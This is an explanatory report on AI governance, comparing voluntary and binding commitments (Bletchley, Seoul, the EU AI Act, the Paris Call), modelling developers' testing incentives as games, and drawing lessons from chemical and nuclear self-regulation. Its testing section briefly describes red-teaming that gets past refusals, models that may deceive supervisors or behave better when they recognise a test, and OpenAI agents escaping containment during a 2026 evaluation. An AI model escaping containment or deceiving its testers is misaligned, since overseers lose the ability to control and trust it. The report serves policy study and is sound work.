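# Voluntary and binding commitments in international AI governance, and whether regulation can keep pace with AI

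## What do voluntary and binding mean in AI governance, and what has been agreed?

AI governance is the mix of laws, agreements, technical standards and company policies that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used. Since 2023 much of the work has concerned frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A fairly small number of companies, called developers, train these models, and most of them are headquartered in the United States or China. Governments worry that a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, or that it could act outside the control of the people running it, and they want to identify such dangers before the model is released.

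International agreements on advanced AI therefore often address testing, and nearly all of them are voluntary. Binding rules exist mainly in the laws of the European Union, a few American states and a few Asian countries, and each applies only to developers who do business in that jurisdiction.

### Promises, soft law and binding rules

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or state that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. A company that misleads its customers may still break consumer law, but any penalty then comes from that law. Lawyers use the term "soft law" for declarations, codes and standards that guide conduct without creating legal duties, so a voluntary commitment that several parties write down together is usually soft law. A binding rule is a legal duty that a law or treaty places on those it covers, and it remains binding even if it is poorly enforced.

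Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, call an arrangement "soft law" if its obligations are looser, its wording is vaguer or outside bodies have less power over it, a definition that includes many treaties. People who write about AI mostly use the term only for commitments that are not legally binding.

Who makes a commitment, and to whom, also matters. States make promises to one another, usually in summit declarations. Companies make promises to governments, as seven American developers did at the White House in July 2023. Companies also write rules for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published documents stating which risks a developer tests for and what it will do if a model exceeds certain limits. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised governments that they would write these frameworks, so much of the detail of that promise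 is in documents that each company drafts, and can amend, alone.

A voluntary commitment applies only to those who make it. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House. The Cato Institute's largely favourable comment on it, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), raised the case of a new developer that emerges later and has not signed. A statute would cover that developer as soon as it met the legal definition.

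### How binding is binding?

The usual framework for distinguishing voluntary from binding commitments comes from international relations. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides legal force into three properties. Obligation means that an actor has a legal duty, so others can judge its conduct by the rules and procedures of law. Precision is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the authority the parties give a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

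Each property comes in degrees and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere binds its parties in quite precise terms but gives almost no authority to anyone else. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise, but its signatories ruled out registering it with the United Nations, which made clear that it created no legal duty.

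Drafters can also soften a formally binding duty by making it depend on circumstances or by adding an exit clause. Parties to the UN climate convention must act to limit greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own development priorities. Most arms control agreements let a state withdraw once it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of the definition so that people could still ask whether legal force improves it. They also left out stringency. A declaration with no legal force can have the same content as a treaty, and a precise rule can be weaker in practice than a vague one. In their example, a road sign that says "drive slowly" may slow traffic more than a limit of 55 miles per hour if drivers would normally do 50. Similarly, a capability threshold (the stated level of ability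 at which a developer is supposed to add safeguards or halt) can be exact and measurable but so far above current models' abilities that it constrains nobody.

### Bletchley, Seoul and the EU AI Act compared

The Bletchley Declaration is about as low on obligation, precision and delegation as a written agreement can be. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to it in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. They affirmed that developers have a particularly strong responsibility for the safety of their systems, including through safety testing, and resolved to work together on identifying the risks. The text contains no specific test, limit or deadline, and no body has authority to interpret it. It belongs in the bottom row of Abbott and colleagues' scheme, next to the Group of Seven and the balance of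 power.

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments rank somewhat higher. Sixteen companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, the Korean firms Naver and Samsung, and the Chinese developer Zhipu. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents, contains the full text, and the word "voluntary" appears in the opening paragraph.

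Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to follow eight commitments. It agreed to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them, and give examples. The company would describe how it plans to keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, it agreed not to develop or deploy the model.

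The remaining commitments concern continued investment in this work, internal accountability and openness. Companies are to report publicly on how they carry out their promises, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments, and explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing their models.

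For a text without legal force, this is fairly precise. It sets out what document each company should produce, by when and with what contents, and the thresholds should allow someone to assess whether a model has crossed them. It is vaguer on the points that matter most for testing. Each company sets its own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate". The text lists external red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, as a best practice, but doesn't specify who does it, with what access, or how long before release. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. There is almost no delegation, since no outside body can rule that a threshold is unreasonable or that a model has passed it. The text is probably most similar to the Helsinki Final Act.

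By contrast, the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies directly to companies that put models on the European market, wherever their offices are, and the European Commission can fine developers that break it. Some of its provisions are more precise than others. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its requirement that developers evaluate such a model by methods that reflect the state of the art leaves more room for interpretation.

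Vague wording causes fewer problems when an institution has the authority to interpret it. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, whose vague phrases courts have developed into detailed law. They rank this combination of vague rules and authoritative interpretation almost as high as full legalization. The Commission's AI Office and the EU's courts could do the same for the AI Act. Abbott and colleagues observe that where no such institutions exist, the actors subject to an imprecise norm mostly interpret it for themselves, which fairly describes the Seoul thresholds.

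### What testing a frontier model involves

Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before it is released to users. To measure capability, testers give the model tasks that resemble steps towards a serious harm, such as breaking into a mock computer network or finding the fault in a laboratory procedure, and compare its results with those of novices or experts. Low scores are hard to interpret, because the model may have failed only because it lacked good tools or enough attempts. Red-teaming tests the safeguards. A released model normally refuses dangerous requests, and red-teamers look for disguised questions, role play or technical tricks that get past the refusal. Behavioural tests examine what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Testers put it in a simulated job, place an obstacle in its way, and watch whether it deceives its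 supervisors or exceeds its permissions. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would elsewhere, and testers cannot reliably rule this out.

Developers' own staff can run all of these tests, and so can an independent evaluator, meaning a public or private tester who does not work for the developer. How much an outside evaluator finds depends heavily on access, for instance to a version of the model without safeguards and to a record of its reasoning, and on having enough time before launch.

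AI safety or security institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Britain set up the first, now the UK AI Security Institute, around the time of the Bletchley summit, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These institutes can draw on government expertise in weapons and cyberattacks that private testers may lack. They have no general legal power to demand a model, so developers provide models by agreement. Four major developers accepted pre-release testing at Bletchley, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the British institute access.

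An auditor checks whether a company follows its stated safety procedures, and a company could pass an audit without any outsider having had access to the model.

Testing before release also comes too late to prevent harm that happens during the tests themselves. OpenAI disclosed that during an evaluation in July 2026 its agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* groups this with similar incidents, all of which happened during testing, before any customer had the systems.

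### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

The summits after Bletchley included more countries and focused less on dangerous models. At Seoul, alongside the companies' commitments, ten countries and the EU agreed to a declaration on cooperation, published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). An annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), committed the same group in general terms to collaborate on the science of AI safety. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that governments also aimed to develop proposals on severe risks in time for the next summit. But that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, ended with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that did not require any testing. Around 60 countries signed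 it, but the United States and Britain declined.

A year later the series reached New Delhi, where more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration of voluntary principles, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the discussion shifted from existential risk at Bletchley to the real-world impact of AI.

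The companies' promises moved in the same direction. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. Leading developers and Indian firms such as Sarvam first promised to improve understanding of how people use AI, in order to inform policy on jobs and other matters. LatestLY's *Ashwini Vaishnaw announces New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports the minister's explanation that this would rely on anonymised and aggregated data. The second promise, reported in Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), was for multilingual and contextual evaluations. These tests are useful for people who use chatbots in languages such as Tamil or Marathi, but a model can do well on them and still be able to plan a cyberattack.

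Dangerous capabilities returned to the agenda in the autumn of 2026. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. A week later, six companies signed the White House accord, accepting internal controls and an outside auditor or evaluator. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirement.

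The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November and, unusually, was signed by both governments and companies. Developers promised to set up ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. These would be used if models hacked or otherwise entered technical systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. The White House accord had already called on companies to prevent such intrusions, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Paris Call's wording is softer on outside testing. In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This commitment is contingent, like the obligation in the climate convention, and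 the Paris Call has no legal force. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth.

The text of the Paris call differs slightly between published versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The Dutch version and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The Canadian page lists six governments and ten companies, while the Dutch page lists nine of each. The call remains open to new endorsements, which may explain most of these differences, though parties to a treaty would settle a word like "verification" before signing. Neither list includes the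 United States or China, and of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear.

The main instruments up to December 2026 are these:

| Date | Instrument | Who is covered | On testing | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven developers, more companies later | Internal and external security testing before release | No |
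| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct | Organisations developing advanced AI | Internal and independent external testing, such as red-teaming | No |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Developers' responsibility for safety testing, in general terms | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, more later | Risk assessment before release, against the company's own thresholds | No |
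| August 2024 | EU AI Act (general-purpose model duties from August 2025) | Developers on the EU market | Evaluation and adversarial testing of models with systemic risk | Yes |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe framework convention on AI | States that ratify it | Testing before first use, "where appropriate" | Yes, for those states once in force |
| February 2025 | Paris AI Action Summit statement | About 60 countries | No specific promise | No |
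| January 2026 | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Large developers | Published safety framework; reports of critical incidents | Yes |
| January 2026 | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of systems above a computing threshold | Identification, assessment and reduction of risks | Yes |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Over 90 countries and organisations | Voluntary principles on trust and cooperation | No |
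| February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Global and Indian developers | Multilingual and contextual evaluations | No |
| September 2026 | Call for control of frontier AI | 21 countries and the European Commission | Appeal for mandatory testing | No |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies | Outside auditor or evaluator to check internal controls | No |
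| November 2026 | Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies (Dutch list) | Support for independent evaluation "where appropriate" | No |

The broadest agreements between states contain the least about testing, and the more detailed commitments come from companies or from legislatures acting alone. No treaty yet requires developers to have frontier models tested. The Council of Europe's convention, the first treaty devoted to AI, places its duties on states and gives them wide discretion over how to meet those duties.

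Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists two more domestic requirements that are on the way: New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent compliance audits in Illinois from 2028. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed compulsory audits and pre-deployment evaluations, but none of those bills has become law, and federal testing of frontier models still depends on the developers' consent.

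## Why would a company keep a promise that nobody can enforce?

An AI developer that agrees to testing this year can refuse next year, or allow fewer tests and less time for them, and no court will stop it. Companies still keep many such promises. Whether AI developers keep theirs depends on what they gain and lose by doing so, and other dangerous industries have relied on similar promises long enough to provide some evidence.

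### What a developer gains and loses

A company that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it risks looking dishonest to customers, regulators and its own staff. People disagree about how serious this risk is. The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, a newsletter published just after the Seoul summit, argued that companies could break such promises without serious repercussions. A reader who had thought about voluntary commitments in other industries replied that this was too simple, pointing to charges of hypocrisy, possible legal claims from misled customers or shareholders, and inertia. Once a large company has a testing team with its own procedures, abolishing the team takes more effort than keeping it.

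Employees can also pressure a company into making a promise, though they may not be able to make the company keep it. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract called Project Maven, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. According to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Google took on a $1.2 billion contract with Israel in 2021, dismissed employees who protested against it, and dropped the pledge in early 2025 after about seven years, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

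Companies may also behave well to hold off legislation. Nash observed that American trade associations adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Wildeford thinks the implicit threat of government action can make self-regulation more than cosmetic, but only while governments and the public are paying attention.

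Finally, developers share an interest in avoiding a serious accident, because the public may blame all of them for what one of them did. But each developer benefits from the others' caution even if it isn't cautious itself, which weakens this motive and gives each a reason to leave the expensive work to the rest.

That work can be very expensive. OpenAI tightened security around its training and evaluations in 2026, and *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as reporting "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delay probably matters more than the money if a rival can use the time to launch first. Wildeford compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off when both do so.

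### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to test a new model thoroughly or skip the tests. The numbers below represent how good each outcome is for them, taking profit, reputation and the risk of an accident together. A's number comes first.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by skipping. Skipping is worth one point more to A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had tested. Promising to test doesn't change this, because a developer who fully believes its rival's promise still does better by skipping.

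A penalty can change this. Let *p* be the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. A lone skipper now gets 4 − *p*, and if both skip, each gets 1 − *p*. Testing is better than skipping when 3 > 4 − *p* if the other developer tests, and when 0 > 1 − *p* if the other skips. Both conditions reduce to *p* > 1. A fine of 5 with a one in ten chance of detection has an expected value of 0.5, so both developers still skip. If the chance of detection rises to three in ten, the expected penalty is 1.5 and both test. Nobody then pays the fine, and both developers are better off than they were without it. Losing customers would work as well as a court-imposed penalty if the expected loss were large enough.

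Repeating the game can sometimes deter developers from skipping tests, as a fine would. Suppose they play it at every release, and each tests until the other skips, then never tests again. A developer that skips once gains one point now and loses two in every later round, so testing is worthwhile if the developer values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But this works only if the rival finds out about the skipped tests and neither developer expects to win so large a lead that later rounds no longer matter.

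The incentives change if the lone skipper's payoff in the original game drops from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same. If B tests, A now does better by testing too, getting 3 instead of 2. If B skips, A still does better by skipping, getting 1 instead of 0. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both test and one where neither does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

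In the assurance game, a credible promise can be enough, because each developer wants to test as long as the other does. Suppose A thinks B will test with probability *q*. A's average payoff is 3*q* from testing and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from skipping. Testing is better when *q* is above one half, so A only has to think B is more likely than not to keep its word.

The promise is hard to make credible. A developer that secretly intends to skip testing also prefers its rival to test, since it then gets 2 instead of 1, so it would make the same promise as an honest developer. A will want evidence beyond B's word, such as published results or a report from an independent evaluator. A weak penalty also helps. An expected penalty of 0.5, which had no effect in the first game, lowers the confidence that A needs in B from one half to one quarter.

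Whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends mostly on how much one of them gains by skipping tests while the others keep testing. The gain is large if testing takes months and a few months' lead brings a lasting advantage. It is small if testing is quick, if customers refuse to buy untested models, or if the developer that skips tests would bear most of the damage from an accident. The same two developers could be in an assurance game over reliability and a prisoner's dilemma over biological weapons, because a model that deletes its users' files hurts the company selling it, whereas a model that helps someone make a pathogen mostly hurts people who aren't its customers.

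### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry is a good test of the theory because American law requires plants to report their toxic emissions each year. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and in polls, most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all members had to join.

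*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. Members adopted six codes containing over 100 management practices in total, but the codes did not specify how far emissions should fall. Companies set their own targets, much as AI developers set their own thresholds under the Seoul commitments. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member of the industry association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

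King and Lenox examined 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The programme grew from 130 to 160 firms after its launch. King and Lenox measured each plant's performance as the difference between its toxicity-weighted emissions and what a plant of that size in that line of business would normally emit, then compared members with non-members.

Large and well-known companies were more likely to join the programme, as expected of firms with a reputation to lose. So were companies that polluted more than others in their line of business, which suggests that some wanted the programme's good reputation to shield them from criticism. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and its rate of improvement rose after 1989, but King and Lenox found that almost all of the acceleration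 came from firms outside the programme.

The result has some weaknesses. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, so they were confident only that membership had not helped. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look worse. Companies also chose whether to join. If those that joined found pollution hardest to reduce, they would have improved slowly even without the programme.

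Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this last problem by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant under study. Suppose local political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey makes membership more attractive to Dow. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing at that plant has changed. Comparing plants that became members this way with similar plants outside the programme should isolate the effect of membership, provided that Dow's clean-up in New Jersey does not make it cheaper to clean up the Louisiana plant.

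The final results, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants that weren't members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining cancelled out roughly four years of progress. An earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, found increases of 7 to 9% in pollution per employee, and only in some of its calculations. The evidence that membership didn't reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it increased it.

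Membership does appear to have reduced accidents over the same years, by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69%, after a similar correction for firms' choice to join. A second method, which matches similar plants, gives a smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. If so, companies kept the part of the promise that was in their own interest, as one would expect from the two games.

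King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the outcome. The industry followed part of this advice by making outside certification compulsory from 2005. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise.

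Later studies do not support this. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. One possible reason is that a certifier can confirm that a company follows its own procedures even if those procedures require very little. An audit of an AI developer's safety framework could have the same limitation.

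The chemical industry's own figures don't show whether Responsible Care, its voluntary program, reduces pollution. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 but doesn't compare members with other companies. In the 1990s, emissions fell faster at companies that had not joined.

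### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In a Nuclear Regulatory Commission hearing transcript, the founders of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) say that within two months of the accident many in the industry had seen the need for a body through which companies could help each other focus on safety. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits a panel appointed by President Carter with recommending such a body. Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*.

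INPO sends experienced plant operators to inspect other companies' plants. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the industry helped write the standards and then gave INPO ample authority to pressure individual members, because utilities recognised that any one company's actions affected all the others.

Financial incentives reinforced this. Devanney, a blogger with a low opinion of the NRC, points out that under the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, the plants in effect insure one another, so a careless operator in one state could cost every other operator money. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right, membership is only formally voluntary, because the expected penalty for leaving is very large.

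INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its own assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In 1991 Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the NRC had access to INPO's reports but still carried out its own inspections, though it sometimes omitted a safety notice if INPO had already warned the industry.

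INPO's share of the credit is hard to determine. The United States has had no comparable nuclear accident since 1979, but nearly every plant joined at about the same time, so there is no group of outsiders to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite this problem as one reason they studied the chemical industry. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place gives most of the credit for the industry's improvement to the utilities' own teams and lists the industry's insurer among the other contributors.

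The nuclear industry's model of self-regulation has not spread easily either. Ellis (2015) asked in the subtitle of *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* why the model works and why it "can't" be replicated. When a presidential commission considered a version for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chairman said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation. Even INPO may be losing influence. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join.

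### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power most in how few companies it has. A few developers can watch one another and agree on standards more easily than 1,500 chemical firms could. They also share a reputation to some extent. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that several incidents involving models from OpenAI and other developers led to calls for tighter regulation of the whole industry.

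Competition is the biggest difference between nuclear power and AI. Rees thought it important that government regulation had reduced competition among nuclear utilities, so an operator that spent longer on safety did not lose its customers to a neighbour. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers and can lose them within weeks, which raises the lone skipper's payoff towards 4. New competitors can also appear at any time, and the nuclear startups' reluctance suggests that newcomers feel less bound by a bargain made before they arrived.

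Peer inspection would be awkward for the same reason. Nuclear operators had little to lose by showing their control rooms to colleagues from other states, but AI developers would be showing unreleased models to the people most eager to copy them. Antitrust law also often limits how far companies can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. One way around both problems is to use a separate body. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford paper that draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power, addresses its recommendations to industry consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum as well as to national regulators. One of RAND's models for AI security is an industry-led consortium that certifies compliant firms. Both proposals would still depend on companies granting access and accepting unwelcome verdicts.

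US nuclear operators must help pay for each other's accidents under the Price-Anderson Act, but no similar law applies to AI developers. The European Commission can fine developers, but no US federal agency can order a frontier model withdrawn in the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor. Much of the pressure on companies to keep their promises therefore has to come from the threat of future legislation, which varies in strength with the political climate.

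AI also lacks the kind of data that made the chemical studies possible. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the government had collected a decade of emissions data from both, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers publish safety reports, but no common measure covers both the companies that made a promise and those that did not. Reputation is therefore a weaker motive, because customers can't punish a company for a broken promise they don't know about.

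Frontier AI is concentrated like the nuclear power industry, but it has the competition and weak sanctions of the chemical industry. The chemical industry's record gives some reason to expect AI developers to keep promises that prevent damage to themselves, but much less reason to expect them to keep promises that prevent damage to others.

### Why a developer might ask to be bound

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in the United States. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, said that AI's growing role in developing AI "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress to act before it adjourned, and wanted the rules to include common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting, and shared measures of how close AI is to improving itself without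 human help.

OpenAI had changed its position considerably. In August 2025 it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to warn that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety (OpenAI, 2025), and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it lobbied against the state's frontier AI law that year. By August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it was asking California to strengthen that law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. In September it endorsed four more California bills, some of which Lehane acknowledged it had not supported before. He attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

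The sympathetic reading follows from the first game. A developer that tests while its rival skips gets 0, the worst possible result. If it has already paid for better safeguards, it has good reason to want a rule that makes its rivals pay for them too. Both developers do better under such a rule than if both skip testing, and neither can achieve this alone. A law would also make each developer's promise easier for the other to believe. On this reading, the request is both sincere and self-interested.

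OpenAI may want regulation because it would raise barriers to entry. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the additional rules OpenAI wanted in California could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Safety staff, monitoring technology and review committees cost a large developer a small share of its revenue, but they could badly slow a new one. OpenAI made a similar point when it opposed state rules in 2025, writing that large firms can absorb such costs while "early-stage teams often cannot". Asking for regulation may also reassure officials and investors after an embarrassing incident. Kimura nevertheless thought that the protections might also be necessary.

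Lehane answers that the federal rules should apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable models, and not to startups or researchers far from the frontier. California's law already works somewhat like this, since its main duties fall on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Such an exemption protects a small firm making a modest chatbot, but it does less for the firm OpenAI has most reason to fear, a challenger approaching the frontier with a fraction of OpenAI's income.

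OpenAI might also gain from having one set of rules instead of many. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) explains that the company's June 2026 blueprint, to which Lehane refers, would write recent state laws into federal law and then stop the states from making their own. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". Little would be lost if Congress kept the standard high and updated it, but if it adopted a weak version and did not update it, OpenAI would have escaped stricter rules in California or New York by asking for regulation. Lehane says that harmonising the rules does not mean freezing them, and he wants states to continue legislating until Congress acts.

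OpenAI's motives may matter less than they seem to, because the same rule can both stop rivals from undercutting a careful developer and raise those rivals' costs. Legislators can judge such a rule without deciding how sincere the company is, by examining whether the work it requires makes models safer and whether it applies only to developers whose models are dangerous enough to need it. They could also look at whether OpenAI keeps supporting a bill once it contains duties that OpenAI does not already meet, because a company that only wants to burden its competitors has no reason to accept new burdens of its own.

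## Have AI companies kept their public safety promises?

AI companies have mostly kept the promises that they could meet by publishing a document, although they published some documents late and never published several others. Their record is weaker on promises that would slow them down or weaken their market position, and four leading developers have loosened their pledges to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. Many other promises concern work inside the company, where outsiders can't easily tell whether it is being done.

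### The White House commitments, scored

Seven AI developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models or runs a programme to catch insider threats. They looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

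The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and other ways to trace AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
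| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The watermarking score overstates compliance, because companies that don't generate audio or images got the points automatically. The eight companies that do averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

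Wang and colleagues found evidence of internal red-teaming at seven companies and external red-teaming at eight. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented tests that covered all the dangers named in the commitment, which include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and bias. Six companies scored zero on red-teaming. These figures probably depend a good deal on what companies choose to publish, since it is unlikely that more companies use outside testers than use their own staff.

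The 53% average for information sharing includes one point, out of four available, that every company got for belonging to a forum. They all got it because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI. Without that point, the average would be 38%. Seven companies belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

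Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues report in their summary that companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights and that 11 of the 16 scored zero, but their results table shows an average of 23% and ten zeros. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data analysis company, which has zero in the summary and full marks in the table. In both versions, most companies had published nothing about weight security that satisfied the researchers.

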